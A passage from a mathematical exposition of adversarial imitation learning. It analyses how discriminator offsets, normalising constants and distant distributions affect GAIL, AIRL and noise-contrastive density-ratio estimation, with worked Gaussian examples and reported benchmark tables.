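where $U(s)$ is the value of a state to the expert, $s'$ is the next state, and $U$ is zero after the last step. Over an episode the $U$ terms cancel except for the one at the start, which is the same for every policy. The difference in return between any two policies is therefore the same under $\log\pi_E$ as under $r$. In the steering example, the expert's log-probability is $-2.303+1.504\,x^2$, which points directly to the missing feature.

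This reply assumes that the expert takes every action with nonzero probability. Otherwise $\log\pi_E$ is infinite for some actions, and the inequalities for bounded rewards don't apply. The learner also has to estimate $\pi_E$ from recordings, so the discriminator class has to contain $\log\pi_E$, an assumption close to the one cloning makes.

The objection remains serious when designers choose features with little idea of what matters. The linear methods' failure on Ant may be an example. After training, a designer can partly check the choice by holding the learner fixed and fitting a second discriminator with extra features. If it scores clearly higher on new data, the features responsible show where the learner still differs from the expert, and the designer can judge whether that difference matters.

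## Discriminators that contain a normalising constant

A discriminator with the right features can still score badly if its constant term, the offset, is wrong. The offset shifts the estimated log density ratio by the same amount at every state-action pair, so an error in it doesn't change which pairs the discriminator ranks as most expert-like. The error can still change the policy's behaviour when the logit supplies the reward.

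### Two distributions from one exponential family

Suppose that $P$ and $Q$ belong to the same exponential family:

$$p(x) = \frac{h(x)\,e^{\theta_P\cdot\varphi(x)}}{Z_P}, \qquad q(x) = \frac{h(x)\,e^{\theta_Q\cdot\varphi(x)}}{Z_Q}.$$

They share the features $\varphi$ and the function $h$, and differ only in their weights. The partition functions $Z_P$ and $Z_Q$ make each density total one. Dividing one density by the other cancels $h$:

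$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = (\theta_P-\theta_Q)\cdot\varphi(x) - (\log Z_P - \log Z_Q).$$

As *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) notes, this is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A linear logit with a free offset can therefore represent it exactly, which makes GAIL's bound tight. *Optimizing Variational Representations of Divergences and Accelerating their Statistical Estimation* (Birrell, Katsoulakis and Pantazis, 2020) extends this to other f-divergences. With $n$ features, finding the best function means finding $n+1$ numbers, the $n$ weights and the offset.

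The steering policies fit this description with the single feature $x^2$. The expert's weight is $\log 4.5$ and its partition function is 10, while the learner's are $-\log 8$ and 1.25. The difference in weights is $\log 36$ and the offset is $-\log(10/1.25) = -\log 8$, as in the tight discriminator found earlier. If we fix the offset at zero, the discriminator has to output 1/2 for the tree, and its best score falls from the full divergence of 0.275 to 0.120, a drop of more than half.

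Suppose that, in a problem with many states, both policies choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\varphi(s,a)}$. The sum that normalises these probabilities differs from state to state, so the log ratio of the two policies contains a function of the state instead of a single constant. The log ratio of how often they visit each state adds another such function, so a linear discriminator needs features that can represent both.

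### The price of a wrong offset

Let the discriminator have the right weights but an offset that is too high by $c$, so that its logit is $\log(p/q)+c$. For KL, the function in the variational bound is $T = 1+\log(p/q)+c$, and the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[T]-\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T-1}] = 1+\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)+c-e^{c}\,\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\frac{p}{q}\right].$$

The last average is 1, so the score falls short of the true divergence by

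$$e^{c}-1-c.$$

A given offset error lowers the score by the same amount for every $P$ and $Q$. In the steering example, where KL is 1.146, an offset error of 2 lowers the score to −3.24.

For GAIL's logistic loss, we can use the exact formula for the gap in JS. An offset error of $c$ changes the output from $D^{\ast}$ to

$$D = \frac{D^{\ast}e^{c}}{1-D^{\ast}+D^{\ast}e^{c}}.$$

Substituting this into the KL divergence between the two coins gives $\log(1-D^{\ast}+D^{\ast}e^{c})-cD^{\ast}$. The average of $D^{\ast}$ under $M$ is 1/2, since half of the pairs come from the expert, so the shortfall is

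$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[\log(1-D^{\ast}+D^{\ast}e^{c})\big]-\frac{c}{2}.$$

If $P=Q$, then $D^{\ast}=1/2$ everywhere and the shortfall becomes

$$\log\frac{1+e^{c}}{2}-\frac c2 = \log\cosh\frac c2.$$

No other pair of distributions makes the gap larger. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality its average is largest when $D^{\ast}$ is constant.

| Offset error $c$ | KL, any $P$ and $Q$ | JS, $P=Q$ | JS, steering example |
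|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

For KL, the gap grows exponentially with a positive error, because the bound averages the estimated ratio itself under the learner. With the logistic loss, the gap grows only in proportion to $|c|$ when the error is large. *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) shows that gradient descent can still take very long to find the right weights and offset if the two distributions are far apart.

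Unequal numbers of learner and expert pairs in a batch can cause an offset error. If each batch contains two learner pairs for every expert pair, and the loss weights all pairs equally, the best logit is $\log(p/q)-\log 2$, so the offset is wrong by −0.69.

### Choosing the offset automatically

For KL we can remove the offset from the problem, as in the earlier calculation of the exact KL gap. If any function $v$ serves as the estimate of the log density ratio, adding the best constant to it gives the score

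$$\mathbb{E}_P[v]-\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{v}].$$

This is the Donsker-Varadhan form of the KL bound. Adding a constant to $v$ raises both terms equally, so the score doesn't change. *Regularized Variational and Spectral Log-Density-Ratio Estimation in the Gaussian Location Model* (Bach, 2026) shows that this score exceeds the ordinary KL score by $Z-1-\log Z$, where $Z=\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{v}]$. If $v=\log(p/q)+c$, then $Z=e^{c}$, and the difference is the gap $e^{c}-1-c$ derived above.

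The Donsker-Varadhan score is therefore at least as high for every function, but its maximum over a class with a free offset is the same. The change can help before training has found the right offset, but it can't close a gap that remains at the maximum. It also leaves the offset undetermined. *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) proves that the log density ratio plus any constant attains the maximum. The constant doesn't affect the measured divergence, but it can cause problems when the function is used to reward a policy. Bach also warns that on finite samples, a few of the learner's samples can dominate the average of $e^{v}$.

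The same average can test a discriminator trained with GAIL's loss. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) suggests training a logit $\ell$ with this loss, because it is more stable, and then using $T=1+\ell$ in the KL bound. If the logit is exact, $\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{\ell}]=1$. For the overconfident discriminator in the two-action example, which outputs 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 4.79 and the KL bound is −2.32, while the true divergence is 0.549. Adding the best constant to $\ell$ raises the bound only to −0.09, because the relative sizes of the weights $e^{\ell}$ are also wrong.

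### A discriminator built from an energy function

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proposed a discriminator in which the constant has a meaning of its own. Their starting point is maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that an expert produces a trajectory $\tau$ with probability

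$$g(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}e^{-C(\tau)}.$$

Here $C(\tau)$ is the trajectory's energy, the total of a learned cost over its steps. The partition function $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-C(\tau)}$ over every trajectory that the environment allows. (The formula assumes a deterministic environment. Otherwise both densities also contain the environment's own probabilities, which cancel in their ratio.)

In most GANs, nobody can compute the density of the learner's output. In imitation learning, however, the policy gives the probability of each of its actions, and multiplying them gives $q(\tau)$. Finn and colleagues put this known density into the formula for the ideal discriminator and learn only the expert's part:

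$$D(\tau)=\frac{g(\tau)}{g(\tau)+q(\tau)}.$$

The logit is $-C(\tau)-\log Z-\log q(\tau)$, where the network learns the energy $C(\tau)$, $-\log Z$ is an offset, and $\log q(\tau)$ is already known. The discriminator is optimal when $g(\tau)=e^{-C(\tau)}/Z$ equals the expert's density. This target stays fixed throughout training, whereas the target for GAIL's logit, $\log(p/q)$, changes with the learner.

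To find the best $Z$, write twice the discriminator's score as

$$2\log 2+\mathbb{E}_P[\log g]+\mathbb{E}_Q[\log q]-2\,\mathbb{E}_M[\log(g+q)],$$

where $P$, $Q$ and $M$ are now distributions over trajectories.

1. Raise $\log Z$ by a small amount. Then $\log g$ falls by that amount, and $\log(g+q)$ falls by $D$ times that amount.
2. The derivative of the expression with respect to $\log Z$ is therefore $-1+2\,\mathbb{E}_M[D]$.
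3. At the maximum it is zero, so $\mathbb{E}_M[D]=1/2$. The discriminator's average output has to equal the true share of expert trajectories.
4. Multiplying both sides by $2Z$ gives
$$Z=\mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\frac{e^{-C(\tau)}}{\tfrac12 g(\tau)+\tfrac12 q(\tau)}\right].$$

The last line is an importance-sampling estimate. There are too many trajectories to sum $e^{-C(\tau)}$ over all of them, so we draw trajectories from some distribution and average $e^{-C(\tau)}$ divided by their density. Here the samples come from $M$, whose density is $\tfrac12p+\tfrac12q$, and we use the model $g$ in place of the unknown $p$.

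Finn and colleagues describe estimates of this kind as unbiased, but that requires $g=p$. Suppose that in the steering example the energy is zero for all three actions. The true partition function is 3. The condition $\mathbb{E}_M[D]=1/2$ gives $Z=4$, because

$$0.55\times\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.1}+0.45\times\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.8}=0.5.$$

With the right energy, zero for the tree and $-\log4.5$ for either turn, the condition gives the correct value of 10.

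Finn and colleagues also show that, at the best $Z$, the gradient for the energy is the one used by guided cost learning, an earlier method for maximum entropy IRL. The policy maximises the average logit, which means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[C(\tau)+\log q(\tau)\big]+\log Z.$$

The policy is trained to achieve a low cost and a high entropy. The constant $\log Z$ appears once per trajectory whatever the policy does, so even a badly wrong estimate of it has no direct effect on the policy step.

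### Why long trajectories cause trouble

A bad estimate of $Z$ still distorts the energy, because the gradient for the energy uses the same weights. Over long trajectories the estimate can be very bad. Take the two-action example, with action probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for the expert and the reverse for the learner, and repeat the decision $N$ times. For one step, the weight $p/q$ is 3 with probability 0.25 and 1/3 with probability 0.75. Its average is 1 and its average square is 2.33. The weight of a trajectory is the product of $N$ such weights, so its variance is

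$$2.33^{N}-1,$$

which is about $2.5\times10^{18}$ for 50 steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proves this kind of exponential growth and shows that dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't remove it.

Nearly all of the total comes from trajectories that the learner almost never produces. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that an accurate estimate needs roughly as many samples as the exponential of the KL divergence. After 50 steps the KL divergence is 27.5, so sampling from the learner alone would take about 850 billion trajectories. The problem may also be impossible to detect from the samples. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the true variance rises from 73,000 at 32 steps to 5.8 billion at 64, but the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes falls.

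Including the expert's trajectories helps a great deal. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) reports that without them the objective often became unbounded when batches were small. In Finn and colleagues' discriminator, the weight divided by $Z$ is $2D$, which is at most 2. But $Z$ is still hard to estimate if the two sets of trajectories hardly overlap, because $D$ is then close to 1 on one set and 0 on the other, and almost any $Z$ gives an average of 1/2. In the 50-step example, raising $\log Z$ by a small amount lowers the average output by only 0.00006 times that amount. By the usual large-sample formula for logistic regression, it would take roughly 18,000 trajectories, half of them from the expert, to bring the standard error of $\log Z$ down to 1, assuming the energy is already exact.

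### AIRL moves to single steps

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the whole-trajectory discriminator and compared it with GAIL and their own method, AIRL, giving each method 50 demonstrations. Higher returns are better.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | −262 | 461 | −11 | −671 |
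| GAIL | −226 | 1,359 | 140 | 1,643 |
| AIRL | −205 | 1,239 | 139 | 1,840 |
| Expert | −180 | 1,538 | 141 | 1,811 |

The whole-trajectory version failed on everything but the simplest task, Pendulum. Fu and colleagues blame high variance and overfitting, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. With 50 demonstrations, a trajectory classifier has only 50 expert examples, while a classifier of state-action pairs has thousands.

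AIRL applies Finn and colleagues' formula to one step at a time:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The logit, which is also the policy's reward, is $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. It contains no product of weights over time and no explicit $Z$. When the learner matches the expert, the logit is zero everywhere, so $f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$.

The normalising constant is now inside $f$. In a deterministic environment, the formula for an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus implies that the expert's log-probabilities add up over a trajectory to the total reward minus $U(s_0)$, where $U(s)$ is the value of state $s$ and $s_0$ is the starting state. This sum is the logarithm of the trajectory's probability, which also equals $-C(\tau)-\log Z$, where the cost $C$ is the negative of the reward. Therefore $\log Z=U(s_0)$, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse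 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives for a fixed starting state. AIRL replaces this one constant for the whole trajectory with a correction at each step, $U(s')-U(s)$, which $f$ has to learn.

This has a cost. A tight bound at the level of single steps requires

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

where $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the shares of time that the expert and learner spend in state $s$. The second term changes whenever the learner does. AIRL therefore loses the fixed target that made Finn and colleagues' discriminator attractive, until the two policies visit the same states.

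GAIL's free logit combines all of these terms into one value. If its network is flexible enough, its bound is as tight as AIRL's, and the two methods had similar returns in the table. However, when the policy matches the expert perfectly, GAIL's logit is zero everywhere and contains no information about what the expert wanted. The basic version of AIRL doesn't provide much more information, because its $f$ is then just the log-probability of the learned policy's actions.

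Fu and colleagues restrict $f$ to the form $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ to obtain a reward that works in other environments. $g$ is the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic and satisfies a condition on how its states connect. They tested whether the reward transfers by training on a four-legged robot and then disabling two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy GAIL had learned before the legs were disabled.

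### When a constant changes the policy

AIRL gives the policy its logit at every step, so an offset error of $c$ adds $c$ to every reward. Over an episode of $N$ steps, this adds

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{N-1})=c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{N}}{1-\gamma}$$

to the return. If every episode has the same length, all policies gain the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. If an episode can end early, a positive constant rewards the policy for keeping it going and a negative one rewards it for ending it. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=1$, surviving for 100 steps instead of 10 is worth an extra 54 units of return. The batch imbalance described earlier would take away 0.69 per step, which encourages the policy to finish quickly.

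GAIL's reward has such a constant even when the offset is right. The reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, and at chance level it equals $\log 2$, or 0.69. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this constant on Hopper, where the episode ends if the one-legged robot falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 instead of training it. Without any demonstrations, the policy reached a return of about 1,000, a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved.

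The same bias hurts performance when the task is to finish quickly. In two simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible or push one block next to another. With GAIL's reward and 600 human demonstrations, the policy failed completely.

Kostrikov and colleagues explain the failure with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A learner takes the same route but goes back from 2 to 1 once before reaching the goal. The ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. The rewards are therefore 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (The paper prints the first two as 0.3 and 0.477, using base-10 logarithms.) With $\gamma=0.99$, the direct route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44, so the policy step favours the loop even though the discriminator identifies the wrong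 move perfectly.

This problem is separate from the gap between the bound and the divergence. An occupancy measure sums to one only if it accounts for all discounted time, including the time after the episode ends. Leaving that time out gives it a reward of zero, whatever reward the discriminator would have assigned. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of an episode and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn its reward. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward then adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every policy's return, regardless of when the episode ends.

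In the three-state example, the expert spends slightly more discounted time in the absorbing state than the looping learner does, so the reward in that state is 0.703 per step. The direct route is then worth 70.0 and the loop 69.0, so the policy step favours the expert's behaviour. With this correction, Kostrikov and colleagues' method quickly learned the robot-arm tasks on which the uncorrected reward had failed.

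*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that rewards that can be positive or negative, like AIRL's logit, avoid the problem. They do remove the constant when the discriminator is at chance level, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner. Most of the learner's rewards are then negative, and the policy often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating. Learning a reward for the absorbing state helps AIRL too, though it requires changes to the environment's code, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes. The *Primer* recommends comparing algorithms on fixed-length tasks, where the problem doesn't arise.

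Most of the locomotion tasks in Ho and Ermon's 2016 experiments can end early when the robot falls. On those tasks GAIL had a built-in bonus for staying upright, while the linear methods' costs could take either sign. This difference, like those in discriminator class and loss, could have contributed to GAIL's advantage, but it can't explain GAIL's large lead on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length.

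## Two distant Gaussians, where a tight bound is slow to reach

A discriminator class that contains the log density ratio can make the bound tight, but only once training finds the right weights. If the expert and learner distributions are far apart, this can take an impractical number of steps, even with only two weights and a convex loss.

Suppose there is one state, and the action $x$ is a real number, such as a steering angle. The expert draws it from a Gaussian with mean $R$ and variance 1, and the learner from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density ratio is

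$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = -\frac{(x-R)^2}{2}+\frac{x^2}{2} = Rx-\frac{R^2}{2}.$$

A discriminator with the logit $bx-c$ therefore gives a tight bound at $b=R$ and $c=R^2/2$. Because the logit is linear in the weights $b$ and $c$, the score is concave in them, so every local optimum is global. But Liu and colleagues prove in their 2021 analysis of noise-contrastive estimation that ordinary gradient descent still needs a number of steps exponential in $R^2$.

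### Noise-contrastive estimation

Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) in 2010 to fit a density model without computing its partition function. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the data from noise with a known density $q$. The classifier has the same form as Finn and colleagues' discriminator, $D=p_\theta/(p_\theta+q)$, where $p_\theta$ is the model.

The classifier's loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, $L=\log 2-B(D)$. If the data are the expert's behaviour and the noise is the learner's, minimising this loss is GAIL's discriminator step. *f-GAN* (2016) describes NCE as a GAN whose generator never changes. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that NCE learns a density model inside the discriminator, while a GAN learns the generator. In the Gaussian example, the NCE model is $e^{-x^2/2+bx}$ times a learned constant, so fitting it is the same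 as training the logit $bx-c$.

NCE works poorly when the noise is easy to tell apart from the data, because a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the density ratio poorly. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem. In the paper's experiments, it typically appeared once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. For the two Gaussians, KL is $R^2/2$, so 20 nats corresponds to $R=6.3$. Policies with many action dimensions can easily be this far apart. If each of Humanoid's 17 action values is off by 1.6 standard deviations, the KL divergence in that state is 22 nats.

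### Why the loss is flat

The lowest possible loss is $\log 2-\mathrm{JS}$. By symmetry, it equals the average of $\log(1+p/q)$ under the learner. Since $\log(1+u)\le\sqrt u$,

$$\log 2-\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\sqrt{p/q}\right]=\int\!\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx=e^{-R^2/8}.$$

| $R$ | KL$(P,Q)$ | $e^{-R^2/8}$ | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.135 | 0.060 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.00034 | 0.000094 |
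| 12 | 72 | 0.000000015 | 0.000000003 |

The curvature of the loss shrinks at the same exponential rate. Its second derivatives are the averages of $D(1-D)$, $xD(1-D)$ and $x^2D(1-D)$ under the mixture $M$. At the solution, $D$ is close to 0 or 1, so $D(1-D)$ is close to zero, everywhere except near the midpoint $x=R/2$, where both densities are proportional to $e^{-R^2/8}$. Near the solution, the gradient is roughly the curvature times the remaining distance, so it shrinks too.

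For $R=8$, the largest curvature is about 8.4 at the start of training, when the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, and 0.0004 at the solution, about 20,000 times smaller. A standard step size for gradient descent is one divided by the largest curvature, here 0.12. This is small enough for the start of training but far too small for the flat region around the solution.

The proof by Liu and colleagues turns this into a lower bound on the number of steps:

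1. Draw a ring around the solution in the space of weights, from a distance of $0.1R$ to $0.2R$. Training starts outside the ring.
2. For step sizes that shrink as $R$ grows, one step is too short to jump across the ring. A step from outside ends at least $0.15R$ from the solution, so gradient descent still has to cover $0.05R$ inside the ring.
3. Every discriminator in the ring already classifies nearly all pairs correctly, so the gradient towards the solution is exponentially small in $R^2$. Dividing $0.05R$ by the progress per step gives an exponential number of steps.

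Liu and colleagues prove that Newton's method also takes exponentially long with its usual safe step size. The method divides the gradient by the curvature, which should cancel the small factor, but the step size is the smallest curvature anywhere divided by the largest, and this ratio is itself exponentially small. Their proof doesn't rule out a better schedule of step sizes.

### A nearly tight bound with the wrong rewards

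At $R=8$ the correct logit is $8x-32$. Take a discriminator with the logit $4x-16$, which has the right threshold, $x=4$, but half the right slope. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log(1+e^{4x-16})\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{4x-16}\big]=e^{8-16}=e^{-8}.$$

The bound is therefore within 0.0004 nats of the true JS divergence, 0.693 (numerically, the difference is 0.0001). Yet every log-ratio reward is half its correct size. The reward is 16 instead of 32 at the expert's mean action, and −16 instead of −32 at the learner's. Averaging the logit under the expert estimates the KL divergence as 16 instead of 32.

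Gradient descent would correct this very slowly. With a step size of 0.12, the first step raises the slope from 4 to about 4.000015. At that rate, reaching 8 would take about 270,000 steps, and the gradient shrinks as the slope rises.

*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that if a classifier's loss is close to the minimum, its estimated ratio is the exact ratio of two distributions close to the real ones. The half-slope ratio, for example, is exact for two distributions that differ from $P$ and $Q$ by only about 0.0001 in total variation. These distributions differ from $P$ and $Q$ mainly in their tails, which have little effect on the loss but determine the ratio where the two policies rarely overlap.

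How much the wrong slope matters depends on how the policy uses the reward:

- **The logit on its own.** Halving every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Ho and Ermon's policy step, TRPO, also limits how far the policy moves in KL, so the scale of the reward has little effect on it unless there is an entropy bonus.
- **The logit with a penalty for leaving the previous policy.** For a single decision, the objective of Arenz and Neumann is best at a density proportional to $q(x)e^{\ell(x)}$, where $\ell$ is the logit. The correct logit gives the expert's distribution. The half-slope logit gives a Gaussian with mean 4, an action the expert almost never takes.
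- **GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$.** Shifting the learner's mean towards the expert raises this reward at a rate of 0.00067 with the half-slope discriminator and 0.00039 with the best one. The tighter bound gives the weaker signal, because the best discriminator is more certain that the learner's actions are not the expert's.

### Steps of fixed length and an exponential loss

Normalised gradient descent uses only the direction of the gradient, so every step has the same length $\eta$:

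$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}.$$

Normalising the gradient works for the two Gaussians because the gradient and the curvature contain the same exponentially small factor, which normalisation removes. Liu and colleagues prove that at least one of the first $O(R^6/\delta^2)$ steps lands within $\delta$ of the solution. Their estimate of the smallest curvature is too large by a factor of order $R^4$, and correcting it changes the bound to $O(R^{10}/\delta^2)$, which is still polynomial. The loss curves least in the direction that changes the slope while keeping the threshold at $R/2$, which is the direction of the half-slope error.

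For other exponential families, the guarantee depends on the condition number, the largest curvature at the solution divided by the smallest. Liu and colleagues could not show that this number stays polynomial for the logistic loss when the distributions are far apart. They therefore propose another loss, eNCE:

$$L_{\exp} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\ell/2}\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{\ell/2}\big].$$

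The best $\ell$ is again $\log(p/q)$, and $1-L_{\exp}$ is a variational bound on the squared Hellinger distance, $1-\int\sqrt{pq}\,dx$. The eNCE loss is also exponentially flat, since its lowest value for the two Gaussians is $e^{-R^2/8}$. But at the solution, all its curvatures share exactly that factor, and dividing it out leaves an average under the distribution halfway between $P$ and $Q$ in the family. At $R=8$ the condition number is about 320, compared with about 2,400 for the logistic loss. With normalised gradients, eNCE reaches the solution in a polynomial number of steps for any exponential family that meets the paper's smoothness conditions.

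The exponential loss also penalises the half-slope logit more. That logit's loss is $e^{-6}$, or 0.0025, which is 7.4 times the minimum. Under the logistic loss, it is only twice the minimum.

Liu and colleagues tested each method for 100 updates on two Gaussian problems. In the first, the means were 16 apart, so the lowest logistic loss is below $10^{-14}$. In the second, two 16-dimensional Gaussians had the same mean but different variances. Normalised gradient descent came closer to the true weights than ordinary gradient descent on both problems, and eNCE with normalised gradients came closer still. The plots show the smallest distance reached so far, so a run that passed near the solution and then moved away would also look successful.

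Liu and colleagues also trained a deep network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 2,000 steps. Normalised gradients lowered the loss much faster with both NCE and eNCE. The true ratio is unknown for MNIST, so they could compare only losses, and the estimated ratio can be badly wrong even when the loss is low. They add that eNCE can be numerically unstable when the distributions are far apart, and that they found it helpful to limit the log ratio or the gradient for each sample.

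### Too few samples near the boundary

The theorems about gradient descent assume exact averages under $P$ and $Q$. Rhodes and colleagues argue that sampling error alone can cause the density-chasm problem. They estimated the density ratio between a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one millionth and a standard Gaussian. Their classifier had a single parameter and could represent the true ratio, and they found the lowest loss by grid search, which rules out slow optimisation as the cause. Even with 10,000 samples, the estimate was far from the truth. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. The KL divergence in this example is 13 nats, so the problem can start well below 20 nats.

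The two Gaussians at $R=8$ have the same difficulty. With 1,000 actions from each policy, the chance that every expert action is larger than every learner action is more than 99%. A steeper slope then always lowers the loss on the sample, so there is no best finite slope, and the final slope depends on when training stops. Normalised gradients don't solve this, because they only make the slope grow towards infinity faster.

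*Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants* (Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski, 2023) proves a related result for the normalising constant alone. With NCE, the squared error in the constant's logarithm is at least about $(4/N)\,e^{R^2/8}$ for these Gaussians, where $N$ is the total number of samples. A standard error of 1 therefore requires at least about 12,000 samples at $R=8$ and 260 million at $R=12$, even if the slope is already known. Both explanations are therefore right, since the exact loss is flat and finite samples contain little information about the ratio.

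### Splitting the ratio into easier ones

Telescoping density-ratio estimation, the method of Rhodes and colleagues, places intermediate distributions between the two and writes the ratio as a product:

$$\frac{p}{q}=\frac{p}{p_1}\times\frac{p_1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{p_{m-1}}{q}.$$

A separate classification problem estimates each factor. To sample from an intermediate distribution, they draw $x_P$ from $P$ and $x_Q$ from $Q$ and combine them as $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,x_P+\alpha x_Q$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For the two Gaussians, this gives another Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean between 0 and $R$. With $R=8$ and intermediate means of 6, 4 and 2, the four log ratios are

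$$(2x-14)+(2x-10)+(2x-6)+(2x-2)=8x-32.$$

Neighbouring distributions are 2 apart and overlap heavily. Halving the slope of the ratio between two neighbours raises its loss by 0.05 nats, nearly 500 times the increase from the same error in a single discriminator spanning the full distance.

On the narrow Gaussian, telescoping gave a better estimate with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. On a 320-dimensional Gaussian problem, telescoping accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats, whereas single classifiers became badly inaccurate above 20 nats. Rhodes and colleagues also modelled MNIST, starting from several noise distributions. The table gives a conservative estimate of the fit in bits per pixel, where lower is better.

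| Noise distribution | Noise alone | Single ratio | Telescoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Neural density model | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

The advantage nearly disappears when the noise already resembles the data. Chehab and colleagues give some theory for the improvement. For exponential families that meet their conditions, a suitable chain of intermediate distributions reduces the error in the normalising constant from exponential to polynomial in the distance.

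*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) points out that every intermediate ratio in the chain adds its own estimation error. Each classifier also trains on samples from only two neighbouring distributions, but the product requires evaluating all the classifiers at the same $x$. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this harmful in their experiments. A linear logit extrapolates correctly in the Gaussian example, but a neural network may not. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) raises the same concern and suggests directly estimating the average log ratio under a third distribution, since a single number is simpler than a function. Arenz and Neumann's objective contains such an average, in which the log ratio between the expert and the previous learner is averaged under the new learner.

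Most of the recent methods replace the chain with a continuous path $p_t$ from $q$ at $t=0$ to $p$ at $t=1$, using

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\,dt.$$

If the mean moves steadily from 0 to $R$, the integrand is $R(x-Rt)$, and it integrates to the correct log density ratio, $Rx-R^2/2$. In practice a network has to learn the integrand. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) tests this on Gaussians whose means differ by 4 in every dimension, so four dimensions correspond to $R=8$. Its method was more accurate than an earlier path method after the same number of training steps, and its best version outperformed the others as the dimension grew. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) uses random paths between the samples to better cover the space between them.

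Computing the integral is slow, which matters if a policy needs a reward at every step. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) avoid numerical solvers, the second by approximating the whole integral in one step. Both papers study two fixed distributions, whereas in imitation learning the path would change after every policy update.

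### When the learner moves

The flat-loss theorem describes a discriminator trained from scratch against a fixed learner. In GAIL, the learner moves towards the expert, and each discriminator update starts from the previous weights. If TRPO limits each policy update to a KL divergence of 0.01, the learner's mean can move by 0.14 per update. It could cover the distance of 8 in 57 updates, provided the reward keeps increasing towards the expert. The half-slope discriminator's reward does, so the learner can move towards the expert before the bound is tight.

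The discriminator's task also gets easier as the learner moves. When the learner's mean reaches 4, the factor $e^{-R^2/8}$ has risen from 0.0003 to 0.14, and the correct logit is $4x-24$. The slope of 4, which was wrong at the start, is now correct. The threshold still has to move from 4 to 6, but the gradient is large because the old threshold misclassifies half of the learner's actions.

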